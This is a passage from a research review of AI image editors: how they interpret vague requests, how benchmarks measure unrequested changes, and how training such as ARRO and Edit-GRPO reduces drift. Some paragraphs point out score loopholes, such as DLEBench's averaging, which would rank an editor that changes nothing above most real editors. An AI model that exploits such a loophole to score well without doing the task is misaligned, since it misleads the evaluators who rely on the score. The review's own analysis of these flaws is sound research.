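Following instructions literally suits people who know what they want, and more than half of the Reddit requests left little room for interpretation. It also keeps the editor from making changes nobody asked for. Ventura and colleagues found some support for the literal approach when they tested editors that reason in writing before they edit. Turning this reasoning on raised the open model Bagel's score from 4.45 to 5.80 on abstract requests, but made results worse on explicit ones. The drawback of a literal editor is that users have to spell out every detail, such as stubble.

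The case for inference is strongest when the request has a right answer that the user hasn't stated. In the experiment in the last row of the table above, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 infer from the picture and the instruction what the result should look like, then write a new prompt. This raised the score of the unchanged editor, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, from 12.9% to 40.5%. In many of the failed cases, then, the editor could draw the right result once GPT-5.1 had worked out what it was.

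Other systems also prepare the request before editing. *MIRA* (2025) reports gains across many types of edit from rewriting ambiguous instructions as short, concrete ones. In *Making Image Editing Easier via Adaptive Task Reformulation with Agentic Executions* (2026), a model first checks for problems such as a small target or an underspecified instruction, then plans the edit accordingly. Liu and Alaniz used a vision-language model to split a compound instruction into one command per object, then edited each object in its own region. This raised scores for following the prompt by up to 1.7 points on a 10-point scale.

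Inference is riskier when the answer depends on taste. A planner that can work out that ice cream melts still has to guess what "better" means to the user. If the guess is wrong and the user never sees the rewritten prompt, they can't tell whether the planner misread the request or the editor failed to carry out the plan. Rewriting can also lose the point of a request, as it did with the Reddit complaint about filters. It tends to make prompts longer too, and long prompts led open models to over-edit in the tests by Ventura and colleagues. They add that turning an abstract request into explicit steps reduces the variety of results. Showing users the new prompt before the edit would help them catch a wrong guess, but would give them more to read.

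Asking the user is the only sure way to find out which cup they meant. Bekris and colleagues' CLARA system uses a language model to ask questions such as whether books should go on the shelf or stay stacked on the table. It then writes a detailed instruction from the answers and produces the picture. Six people tried it on three vague requests, including "tidy the desk up", and rated from 1 to 5 how well the result matched their intention. Gemini 2.0 averaged 1.40 without questions and 2.97 with CLARA's detailed instructions. CLARA's own image tools averaged 2.90.

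Since the same model made the pictures with and without questions, the questions probably account for most of the improvement. But only six people took part, the models date from early 2025, and even the better average falls just short of the middle of the scale. Clarifying what the user wanted was not enough when the editor couldn't produce it. Bekris and colleagues also don't report how many questions people had to answer, though having to answer them is the main drawback of this approach.

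One clarifying question may often be enough to resolve an ambiguous request. In *AQuA* (2026), GPT-5 supplied a single clarifying hint for each of 100 highly ambiguous questions about pictures, and two small models then answered 80% and 73% of them correctly. The test did not involve image editing, and GPT-5's hints addressed exactly what was unclear, which a real user's reply may not.

Getting an AI system to ask a question at all is a harder problem. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, using software for graphic design, video, audio and 3D work. In some of the 152 interactive tasks, the opening instruction lacked necessary information, and the agent was supposed to ask a simulated user for it before going ahead. The instructions for one agent, Kimi-K2.6, told it to ask a precise question if anything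 was ambiguous or missing.

Kimi-K2.6 completed 25.7% of the interactive tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 27.6%. Both did worst on the tasks that required them to ask a question. They rarely asked and usually committed to their first guess, so giving an agent a button for asking, or even instructing it to ask, does not ensure that it will. These agents do much more than edit pictures, and newer ones may ask more readily, but a chat assistant that calls an image editor must also choose between asking and guessing.

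Offering several versions avoids the questions and lets people react to pictures, which may be easier than describing a preference, but it works only if the versions really differ. Ventura and colleagues ran 100 requests, in both abstract and explicit form, ten times each through FLUX.2 and Gemini 3.1. The abstract requests gave more varied pictures, especially with Gemini, so running a vague request again can produce real alternatives. In the Google study of Gemini conversations, many people who made pictures for fun restarted with much the same prompt, and they may already get alternatives this way.

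Ventura and colleagues didn't test whether people found a version they wanted among the ten. Each extra version takes time and computing power, and the user has to check it for unrequested changes. For an explicit request, the versions may differ mostly in their mistakes.

AI developers' published guidelines call for assistants both to infer what users want and to ask them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) favours interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) favoured asking when necessary, rather than guessing, if a person was there to answer, and asking much less if nobody was. If the user still has the original picture, guessing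 can be better even when they are there to answer, because they can often judge a finished edit faster than they can answer a question.

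## Measurements of changes nobody asked for

Even an editor that interprets a request correctly may change things the user never mentioned. To measure these changes, researchers have to decide which parts of the picture should have stayed the same, then compare those parts with the source image. There are several ways to compare them, and all can give a bad edit a good score.

### Pixel error

A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a program subtracts each pixel of the source from the same pixel of the edited picture, squares the differences and averages them. This average is the mean squared error (MSE), and

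PSNR = 10 log10(1/MSE).

An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels, which means a typical error of 10% of the full range, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. At 30 decibels the typical error is about 3%, and at 40 it is 1%. Researchers usually leave out the area of the requested edit, so that removing a sign on request doesn't count as an error.

PSNR gives every pixel the same weight, but people care much more about some pixels than others. Suppose an editor removes the sign from the brick wall and also gives the passer-by a different face. If the face covers 0.5% of the picture and its pixels are typically off by 30%, the PSNR is still 33.5 decibels. If the editor leaves the face alone but makes the whole picture 5% brighter, the PSNR drops to 26, though most people would prefer that result. A harmless shift of a few pixels also lowers the score, because some brick pixels are then compared with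 mortar pixels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, but small shifts affect it too. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026), researchers had three editors generate from a caption for some of their steps. SSIM outside the edited area fell significantly in every setup. They also asked GPT-4.1 to score the edits out of ten, marking down only changes that the instruction hadn't requested. With a fixed interval of caption steps, this score moved by at most 0.16 points, and no difference was significant. The researchers conclude that the two scores measure different things. GPT-4.1 may also have missed some real changes, as vision-language models did when they judged the Reddit edits.

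### Features, faces and judges

Other measures compare the lists of numbers with which networks such as CLIP and DINO describe a picture's content. A program calculates how closely the two pictures' lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two images' feature lists point in the same direction. LPIPS, a related measure, compares features across the picture and gives a distance. Feature measures are less sensitive to small shifts than pixel-by-pixel measures, but two people who look alike can have very similar lists. *AnchorEdit* (2026) warns that CLIP-based scores often miss gradual changes in a subject's identity.

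A network trained to tell people apart is better suited to checking faces. Jiang and colleagues use one called ArcFace, and they check printed words with text recognition and pixel error. A face score doesn't cover the person's clothes, hands or dog, and it requires a face that is clear enough to recognise.

People and VLM judges can take the instruction into account, but the result depends on what the researchers ask them. The rubric in *VibeEdit* (2026) includes a yes-or-no question on whether the editor made any unnecessary changes. *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which an edit with slight drift can still get 4. The same edit could therefore fail the first test and do well on the second.

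### Scoring the edit and the rest separately

All the similarity measures give a perfect score to an unedited copy of the source. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, tried to fix this flaw with a measure called BPM, which scores the edited objects and the rest of the picture separately.

A language model first reads the instruction and names the object before and after the edit, for example a clock that should become a street sign. It also works out whether the object should move or change size. Other models then find and outline the object in both pictures. The program gives 0 or 1 each for position and size. Within the object's area, it uses CLIP to check whether the picture changed in the way the words did, from "clock" to "street sign". Outside the outlines, it measures pixel distance from the source. The total is

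BPM = 0.7 × (modification + preservation) + 0.3 × (position + size),

after rescaling the modification and preservation scores.

Li and colleagues tested each measure for bias by using it to score three pictures: a correct edit, the source with some noise added, and a new picture generated from the instruction alone. The table shows how often each type of picture got the best score. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text.

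| Measure | Noisy copy of the source | New picture | Correct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO similarity | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Pixel distance | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| CLIPScore | 4% | 83% | 13% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| BPM | 12% | 1% | 87% |

The wrong answers in this test are extreme, so it doesn't show whether BPM would detect a slightly altered face. A comparison with human ratings was closer to normal use. For pairs of local edits, BPM's rankings matched people's preferences 80% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 70% for pixel distance. The editors, including InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2, are now several generations old.

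*DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editors on edits to small objects, where it is easy to change the wrong thing. Its 1,889 editing tasks use crowded pictures originally meant for visual reasoning tests. Most of the target objects cover less than 1% of the picture.

Their four-level scale for following instructions gives an edit 1 if the editor missed the target, 2 if it found the target but did the wrong thing, 3 for "over modification" and 4 for a flawless result. Over-modification means that the editor made the requested change but also altered the object in other ways, such as turning a T-shirt into a hoodie when asked only for a new colour. In one example, an editor correctly turned a red bus yellow but also changed the lettering on its windows. BPM's preservation score leaves out the whole target object, so it would not count the changed lettering as a side effect.

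A separate four-level consistency scale rates the rest of the picture, from a completely different scene to no visible anomalies. Four people who applied the scales agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for the instruction scale and 0.92 for the consistency scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that naming specific failures gives more reliable scores than asking whether "most" of a picture stayed the same.

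For the main results, a vision-language model scored the edits from 0 to 100, using outlines drawn by people. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest for following instructions (49.0) and got 82.1 for consistency, though it often changed more than it was asked to. GPT-Image-1 scored 45.3 for following instructions but only 35.2 for consistency, because it often changed other things when it failed to find the target. Bagel-Think, an open model, followed instructions less well (35.6) but had the best consistency score (86.4), because it tended to leave the picture alone when it missed the target.

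Hong and colleagues prefer an editor to be cautious about changing a picture when it is unsure. This protects the picture, but their overall ranking averages the scores for following instructions and for consistency, so it rewards inaction. An editor that returned every picture unchanged would score 0 for instructions and 100 for consistency, and its average of 50 would beat seven of the ten editors.

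*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) used human raters to study how edits fail. Its 3,600 tasks cover editing pictures and making them from scratch, and include photographs, artworks, diagrams and screenshots. Three people rated each result from 14 models and marked the objects and regions that lowered its score.

Some editors sometimes discarded the source and returned an entirely new image. OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit did this in 17% of cases, FLUX.1 Kontext in 14.4%, InstructPix2Pix in 3.4% and IC-Edit in 0.6%. Models also made the opposite mistake of returning the source unchanged, and they tended to make one of these mistakes much more often than the other.

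Keeping the source image was not enough to satisfy the raters. On edits requested in words alone, InstructPix2Pix had the lowest overall score, 0.45 out of 1, and GPT-Image-1 had the highest, 0.82. These scores are based on ratings of relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, coherence and visual flaws. None of these specifically measures preservation, so a good overall score doesn't show that an editor left the rest of the picture alone.

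### Keeping a person recognisable

The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a trade-off between following instructions and preserving identity. Its main evidence comes from ByteMorph-Bench, a set of 613 edits that involve movement, such as a change of pose. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the instructions well but preserved identity poorly, while SeedEdit was more consistent but followed instructions less well. This fits the Reddit comparison, in which GPT-4o distorted faces more often than SeedEdit did.

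An edit can look realistic and make the requested change but still fail to preserve the subject's identity. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three older editing methods on photographs of the retina. Researchers want such edits to show how the same eye would look if one thing about it were different, so an edit is useless if the result looks like someone else's eye. When the researchers chose the settings of one method, SDEdit, only for realism and a successful edit, readers judged the edited picture to show a different eye more often than the same one. For SDEdit and one of the other methods, a weaker setting preserved identity better and hardly affected realism or success. With the two other methods, readers could tell whether two pictures showed the same eye about as well as they could with pairs of real photographs.

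No 2026 benchmark seems to test everyday faces on a large scale, so evidence about current editors comes from broader tests. In RISEBench++, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored highest for preserving the appearance of things unrelated to the instruction. Yang and colleagues think recent models do this well and that reasoning is the greater problem. But a vision-language model scored each picture as a whole, so an edit could score well despite a small change to a face.

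### Measuring several edits in a row

Jiang and colleagues also found drift with Qwen-Image-Edit. A test for drift has to compare the latest result with the original, because each step may look harmless compared with the one before. In AnchorEdit, a vision-language model is given the original, the previous picture and the current one, and scores the result on a ten-point scale. It gives 5 or 6 when the subject is still identifiable but the face or clothes have noticeably changed, and 3 or 4 when the subject looks like a different person or object.

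PSNR can improve while a picture gets worse. *Agent Banana* (2026) found that, for several editors, PSNR rose steadily from turn to turn in areas that an automatic threshold classed as unedited, even as the pictures became less faithful to the original. The researchers suspect that repeated regeneration moved the whole picture towards textures the model tends to produce, which made the measured changes in the background smaller.

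Longer tests also take more work to prepare. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* has sequences of two to five edits, but nobody can mark the area for the next edit until the editor has produced the previous picture, so every new editor would need new markings.

*ACEdit* (2026) argues that even five edits are too few for drift to build up, and uses 252 sequences of ten edits. In the 148 sequences with a suitable object that lies mostly outside the edited objects, the researchers measure how much that object has changed. They also score how well the editor followed the last instruction, so that it can't look stable by skipping edits. *MTEdit* (2026) uses sequences of eight edits. By the last one, pictures from OmniGen2 and the FLUX models differed substantially from the source in ways nobody had requested. Most editors, including closed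 ones, showed growing flaws, such as artefacts in the sky. The model that resisted drift best was built by the same researchers who designed the test.

### Changes that the edit requires

If a user asks an editor to remove a lit lamp, its glow on the wall and the shadows it casts should also go. A test that compares everything outside the lamp's outline with the original image would give a better score to an editor that left the glow in place.

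*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with 900 edits that have physical consequences, such as new shadows, reflections or melting. For each edit, people marked where the consequences should appear, and GPT-5 drafted four or five yes-or-no questions about those areas. A vision-language model answers the questions, and the share of correct answers is the editor's accuracy. The researchers also calculate the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) outside the edited area.

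GPT-Image-1.5 had the highest accuracy with plain instructions, at 67.1%, followed by Nano Banana Pro at 66.2%. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 48.9%. These percentages depend heavily on which model acts as the judge. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL answered the questions instead of GPT-5, GPT-Image-1.5 still came first but scored only 56.6%.

The two measures conflict most clearly on edits that affect the whole scene, such as turning day into night. On these edits, the open editor DiMOO had the highest PSNR, 22.6 decibels, but the lowest accuracy, 22.5%. GPT-Image-1.5 had the highest accuracy, 74.4%, but a PSNR of only 11.3 decibels.

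However, a low PSNR doesn't prove that an editor got the physics right. When Pu and colleagues described the expected result in the instruction, the accuracy of the open model Bagel rose from 45.1% to 65.6%, but its PSNR fell from 28.4 to 15.2 decibels. They attribute this to a trade-off between realism and preservation. In the reflection category alone, PSNR fell from 33.1 to 18.7 decibels, which means the typical error grew from about 2% to 12%. That seems like more change than correct reflections would need, so Bagel was probably also making other changes, which PSNR can't distinguish from the necessary ones.

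In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) avoided the conflict by photographing the correct result. They took 1,000 pairs of indoor pictures, one with a lamp on and one with the same lamp off. An editor received one picture of a pair and had to produce the other. A model that did nothing still sometimes scored best on ordinary similarity measures, so the researchers isolated the effect of the lamp.

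They divided each pixel of the edited picture by the same pixel of the source, which shows how much brighter or darker each spot became. They did the same with the real pair. They then standardised both sets of ratios, *E*, and compared them:

S(E) = (E − median) / MAD,

error = mean |S(E_real) − S(E_edited)|.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely the ratios vary. This step removes differences in the lamp's brightness and colour and in the exposure of the whole photograph. The metric therefore penalises a missing shadow but not a brighter lamp or a colour cast over the whole picture, although a user might well count the colour cast as a side effect.

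Nano Banana Pro had the lowest error of six editors, 0.81 for turning the lamp on and 0.77 for turning it off. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 2.34 and 1.89 and tied for last overall, despite leading most categories of PICABench. Its pictures might be slightly misaligned, which could explain part of this because the method compares images pixel by pixel. But GPT-Image-1.5 was also among the two worst on a second measure that leaves out sharp edges. The two results may also differ because PICABench relies on a VLM judge, which may accept light that looks plausible but is wrong. When Küchler and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the more realistic of a real photograph and an edit by FLUX.2 Max, it chose the photograph only 24.6% of the time.

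Other benchmarks use different rules for what may change. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) tells its judge to penalise any visible change outside the edited area, however small, but also to penalise missing or incorrect shadows. Taken literally, these rules would mark down an editor asked to remove a lamp whether it removed the lamp's glow or left it. The table shows how each benchmark's rules treat an editor that correctly removes the glow along with the lamp.

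| Benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| BPM, by Li and colleagues | Preservation falls, because the wall lies outside the lamp's outline |
| MIRA-Bench's background measures, by Liu and Alaniz | They get worse for the same reason |
| DLEBench, by Hong and colleagues | No penalty for a change in overall lighting, but no credit either |
| ImagenWorld, by Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues | No fixed rule, but raters can mark leftover shadows as a flaw |
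| RISEBench++, by Yang and colleagues | The judge decides whether the light is related to the instruction |
| RE-Edit, by Ding and colleagues | The edit needs correct light and shadow to pass the physical check, and doubtful cases fail |
| PICABench, by Pu and colleagues | Accuracy rises and PSNR falls |
| Lamp photographs, by Küchler and colleagues | The error falls, because the real photograph shows the same change |

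Comparison with a real photograph works best for the lamp, but it is limited to changes that someone can make in front of a camera. Küchler and colleagues needed about five minutes for each pair of photographs and had to work indoors because daylight overpowered the lamp. A researcher could photograph a wall before and after taking down a sign, but couldn't make a man ten years younger for a second photograph. For edits like that, a person or a VLM has to judge which other changes the request made necessary.

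## Experiments on why editors change too much, and on training them not to

Researchers have tested whether the generating network, the compression or the rewards used in training cause editors to change things nobody mentioned. They have only partly tested whether flawed training examples do. Two other explanations are still plausible guesses: editors may learn to link features that often appear together, and training may bias them toward attractive pictures.

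### Regeneration and compression

In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked editors to change nothing, and tested the generating network (a diffusion transformer, or DiT) separately from the autoencoder. In one test, they ran the network ten times and passed the compressed code straight from one round to the next, so the autoencoder could not damage the picture between rounds. In another, they compressed and rebuilt a picture ten times without the network. They ran both tests on FLUX.2 and on an editor built on Stable Diffusion 3.

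The network caused most of the drift in colour, tone and overall structure, and compression sometimes kept the colours steadier. Compression had more effect on fine detail, and its error stayed fairly stable from round to round. These findings contradict a common view that repeated compression is the main cause of drift.

In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems without retraining anything. They modified the autoencoder so that decoding a code and re-encoding the result returns the same code. They also added a correction that compares the code before and after each edit and undoes the small changes, on the assumption that requested edits are strong and local while drift is weak and widespread. After ten "no change" rounds on 120 images with FLUX.2 Klein, the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.41 with neither fix, 0.35 with the new autoencoder,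 0.32 with the correction and 0.16 with both.

After fifty rounds, the pictures were about as degraded with either fix alone as with no fix, but using both largely prevented the drift. Libman and colleagues explain that the correction restores the previous code, including any damage compression has already done to it.

Both the network and the autoencoder therefore cause drift. But these tests repeat a request for no change many times, so they are less informative about a single real edit. They also show where the error arises, but not why a network that receives the source image as input fails to copy it.

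### Flawed training examples

Editors may change too much because they learn from bad examples. If the "after" picture in a training pair contains a change that the instruction doesn't mention, the editor learns to make such changes. Many "after" pictures come from other AI editors. For *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing*, Yin, Hang and colleagues (2026) had FLUX.1 Kontext produce the "after" pictures for 1.8 million examples, then filtered out the poor ones automatically.

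Such filters remove many examples. Mao and colleagues used a vision-language model to filter SEED-Data-Edit, one of the datasets they used to train VAREdit, by checking whether the difference between the two pictures matched the instruction precisely, with nothing extra. They discarded about a million examples and kept 3.92 million from this and another dataset. *UnicEdit-10M* describes pairs with no visible edit, pairs where the edit doesn't match the instruction, and pairs with other faults, such as deformed limbs. For mismatched pairs, its filter rewrites the instruction to fit the picture. *VIBE* (2026), which presents a compact editor, also reports strict filtering for consistency with the source.

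Flaws can also spread from one type of edit to another. To get an example of adding an object, dataset makers may take an example of removing one and swap the before and after pictures. *NoHumansRequired* (2025) warns that if the removal left a smudge, the editor may learn to put new objects over smudges instead of where it is instructed to.

None of this shows how much the flaws matter. *Complex-Edit* (2025) found that very complex instructions often made real photographs look synthetic, especially with the editor UltraEdit. UltraEdit's training data had a much higher share of synthetic images than the data for the two editors compared with it. GPT-4o's results also lost their realistic look, but its training data are secret. Synthetic training data may explain the effect, but this is only an inference, because editors differ in many other ways.

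*Instruct-CLIP* (2025) comes closer to an experiment. It refined the instructions in InstructPix2Pix's training data and added a new training objective. In the examples shown, the resulting editor made fewer changes to irrelevant parts of the picture. Both the refined data and the new objective improved its scores, but those scores measure general similarity to a text or picture, so they don't show how much the refined data reduced such changes.

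Even accurate training pairs could teach an editor unwanted associations. Chen and colleagues give the example of "add glasses", which also subtly alters a person's hair and skin. If people with glasses are older on average in the training pictures, the most likely picture of this person with glasses may also show them as slightly older. This explanation fits how an editor learns, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. A good test would be to retrain the same editor on pictures in which glasses are equally common at every age.

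### Rewards for the whole picture

Many editors learn first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. The model makes several edits, a program scores them, and training makes edits like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that scores based on human preferences mix together several qualities, including beauty. Someone who glances at an attractive result may not notice that the background has changed.

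The evidence that a bias toward attractive images causes unrequested changes is indirect. AI edits made for Reddit requests had higher aesthetic scores than the original images, and He and colleagues show Qwen-Image-Edit beautifying a person when asked only to add something to the picture. Neither finding shows that a training reward was responsible.

Experiments do support the broader claim that rewarding the picture as a whole increases side effects. In *Edit-GRPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1 Kontext before and after training with Edit-R1, which uses such a reward. The model's overall editing score on the GEdit-Bench benchmark rose from 6.04 to 6.84 out of 10, but the share of pixels outside the edited area that stayed almost the same fell from 57.6% to 52.0%. Qwen-Image-Edit showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain in its editing score.

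### The principle of minimal change

Chen and colleagues think editors change too much because nobody has explicitly trained them to change little. Their principle of minimal change, which comes from research on cause and effect, is that an intervention should alter only the intended attributes.

Earlier researchers tried to enforce this by penalising the difference between the latent code before and after the edit:

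penalty = λ × Σ |z_after − z_before|,

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the code and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The hope was that most of the numbers would stay exactly the same. Chen and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't work well for modern editors.

The penalty tends to shrink all the differences a little instead of setting most of them to zero, so the edit still affects everything, but more weakly. Even if only a few numbers changed, the decoder is so complex that a small change in the code could alter large parts of the image. The methods that use such penalties also need labelled attributes or pairs of pictures that differ in one known way, which are expensive or don't exist for most requests.

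Chen and colleagues take the first two points from earlier research and don't test the penalty on FLUX.1 Kontext themselves. The correction by Libman and colleagues suggests that working in the latent can help. It sets every small difference to exactly zero, which avoids the problem of uniform shrinking, and it does preserve the picture. However, it assumes that the user wanted every large change.

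### How ARRO trains an editor

Chen and colleagues' own method, ARRO (October 2026), evaluates the finished picture instead of the code. They applied it to FLUX.1 Kontext with about 10,000 instructions to add, remove, move, replace or recolour an object, or to change what a person or animal is doing. The training data contain only source images and instructions, with no correct results to copy.

For each instruction, the editor makes 16 edits from different starting noise. A vision-language model compares each edit with the source image and writes two lists instead of a score, one of requested changes the editor didn't make and one of unintended changes.

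The model may describe one fault in two ways or split it into several, so the lists are not yet comparable. A language model merges the lists for all 16 edits into a shared rubric, again with separate parts for unimplemented and unintended changes. It combines duplicates, drops vague entries and removes any "unintended" change that the instruction asked for or directly implied. The vision-language model then answers yes or no to every item in the rubric for each edit. It can't add new items, and it must answer no when in doubt.

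Each edit gets two rewards, minus the number of its unimplemented changes and minus the number of its unintended changes. The program normalises each reward within the group of edits,

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and combines them as 0.3 × A_unimplemented + 0.7 × A_unintended. After rescaling the results across the training batch, it adjusts the network to make the steps that led to above-average edits more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

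Suppose an editor is told to remove the metal sign from the brick wall, and it makes only three edits. Edit A removes the sign and its shadow but also changes the passer-by's face and some distant bricks. Edit B removes the sign but leaves its shadow. Edit C is an unchanged copy of the source.

For edit A, the vision-language model might list "the man's face is different", "the pedestrian has a longer nose", "the bricks on the far left have moved" and "bricks cover the place where the sign was". The language model would merge the two remarks about the face and delete the last entry because the instruction implies that change, leaving two unintended changes.

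| Edit | Unimplemented changes | Unintended changes | A_unimplemented | A_unintended | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | +1.22 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1.22 | +0.71 | +0.13 |

Training would favour edit B, but also slightly favour edit C, which did nothing, over edit A, which did everything the user asked. With equal weights, C would come last. In a group of 16, some edits may well remove the sign and shadow and change nothing else, and those would score higher than all three.

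Normalising the rewards separately matters when one count varies much more than the other. If unintended changes range from 0 to 10 and unimplemented ones only from 0 to 1, the unimplemented changes would have little effect on the sum of the raw counts. When Chen and colleagues merged the rewards before normalising them, the trained editor did worse than the original.

The process needs 33 model calls for each group of 16 edits, and the full training took about 300 GPU-hours. The finished editor runs without these checks, so they don't slow down the user's edits.

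### What ARRO achieved

Chen and colleagues' main measure is EditScore, a VLM judge that rates edits from 0 to 10. Training raised FLUX.1 Kontext's average score over four benchmarks from 5.21 to 5.88, with gains on all four. Bagel averaged 5.80 and still scored higher than the trained Kontext on two of them. The same training raised the score of a second editor, OmniGen2, from 5.06 to 5.59 on three benchmarks.

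To check that the rewards mattered, the researchers kept the training method but replaced ARRO's rewards with EditScore's own ratings for following the prompt and for consistency. The average EditScore fell to 3.78, well below the untrained editor's score. So neither reinforcement learning alone nor training on rewards close to the test explains ARRO's gain. It isn't clear why this version did so badly, but its rewards left out picture quality, which also counts towards EditScore.

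The evidence is weaker that ARRO's editor preserves pictures much better. EditScore's rating for following the prompt rose from 6.60 to 7.35, while its consistency rating fell slightly, from 8.36 to 8.31. The higher overall score therefore comes mostly from following the prompt better, even though training weights unintended changes more heavily.

In a more direct test on 600 examples, the researchers outlined the target object and measured the average pixel difference everywhere else. ARRO reduced this difference by 8.4%, leaving more than 90% of it. The version trained on EditScore's ratings reduced it by 6.8%, despite its poor overall score, so ARRO's special rewards account for only a small part of the improvement in preservation.

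The 8.4% may understate the benefit to users, because a few repaired faces would hardly affect an average over so many pixels. But Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the training to check whether such a small difference could be due to chance.

Ten computer science students also preferred ARRO's results to those of the version trained on EditScore's ratings, choosing ARRO's in 61% of comparisons and the other version's in 23%. This is a weak test, because the version trained on EditScore's ratings scored below the original editor. For OmniGen2, the students did compare the trained editor with the original, and preferred the trained one by 53.5% to 28.7%. They judged overall quality, not how well each editor preserved what it wasn't asked to change.

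The gains also varied by type of edit. On AnyBench, which has 50 prompts for each of 18 types, the EditScore for moving objects rose from 2.51 to 4.09, but the score for removing them fell from 5.85 to 5.62. The drop is small and could be due to chance, but removal was the most common request on Reddit.

ARRO depends on how accurately the vision-language model perceives images. Two people who checked 565 items from the merged lists agreed that 553 described something visible in the pictures. They did not measure how often the model assigned an item to the wrong edit. In a separate test on 20 images of simple computer-generated objects, the largest models tested gave the correct number of unintended changes in 70% of cases.

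In one clear failure published by Chen and colleagues, the trained editor was asked to "include a delicious cake" and added one, but removed the dish that was already there. This counts as an unintended change because their own rules for this type of edit require existing objects to remain. They call the instruction ambiguous, and someone might want the cake instead of the dish. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

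### Separate rewards for separate regions

Xu and colleagues also reward editing and preservation separately, but they divide the picture by area. In Edit-GRPO, a language model names the object to be edited, and a segmentation model outlines it in both the source and the result. The two outlines are combined to form the edit region. One reward, based mainly on a vision-language model's score, measures how well the edit follows the instruction and trains only the tokens inside that region. A second reward measures how similar the rest of the picture is to the source and trains only the tokens outside the region.

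The table gives results for FLUX.1 Kontext on GEdit-Bench, including versions that use only one of the rewards or add them together. "Unchanged pixels" means pixels outside the edit region that stayed almost the same.

| Training | Unchanged pixels | PSNR outside the edit | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 22.4 dB | 6.04 |
| Edit reward only | 52.5% | 21.2 dB | 6.44 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 24.5 dB | 5.09 |
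| Both, added together | 57.9% | 22.8 dB | 6.15 |
| Both, applied by region (Edit-GRPO) | 60.3% | 22.9 dB | 6.34 |

Edit-GRPO improved both editing and preservation, though the gains are again modest. For FLUX.1 Kontext, the rise in PSNR corresponds to a typical error about 6% smaller. Qwen-Image-Edit gained more: its share of unchanged pixels rose from 56.7% to 63.0%, its typical error fell by about 15%, and its editing score rose from 7.70 to 7.83. Edit-R1 still gave FLUX.1 Kontext a higher editing score than Edit-GRPO did, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares only about the requested change.

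The pixel-based reward makes Edit-GRPO less dependent on a vision-language model's judgement, but it also penalises necessary changes outside the outline, such as removing a lamp's glow along with the lamp. ARRO's language model is supposed to recognise that the request implies such changes.

### Finding where to edit first

He and colleagues reduce side effects without training. While the editor is running, their program works out which area to edit, so the user doesn't have to draw a mask. It then keeps the rest of the picture close to the source.

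The program starts with the network's attention, which shows roughly which image tokens are connected to the relevant words, such as "sign". Because this map is noisy and often misses parts of an object, the program separately averages the features of the tokens inside it and those outside it. It then assigns each token to the average that the token resembles more.

To remove an object, the program searches the source tokens, since the object is visible in the source. To add one, it searches the output tokens, since the new object exists only in the picture being generated. To replace one, it uses both. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, it overwrites the output tokens outside the area with the source's code, mixed with the amount of noise appropriate for that step.

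The table shows the results on EdiVal-Bench, which has 572 photographs. GRAG is another method that adjusts the network's attention without training.

| Editor | Following instructions | Consistency outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.80 | 90.14 |
| With GRAG | 67.31 | 93.33 |
| With task-aware localisation | 71.15 | 94.37 |
| Step1X-Edit | 59.09 | 94.03 |
| With GRAG | 59.62 | 94.60 |
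| With task-aware localisation | 60.84 | 94.79 |

For Qwen-Image-Edit, localisation closed about 43% of the gap to a perfect consistency score of 100. This improvement is good evidence that full-frame regeneration causes side effects, because He and colleagues did not retrain the network and only limited where it could make changes. Localisation helped Step1X-Edit, which was already more consistent, much less.

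The method has trouble when the editor shifts the viewpoint, because the preserved background no longer lines up with the new content and the result can look like two photographs stitched together. Holding the background in place at later steps as well made the pictures look less natural. The program also needs to know what type of edit the user wants, and a mistake about the type would make it look in the wrong place.

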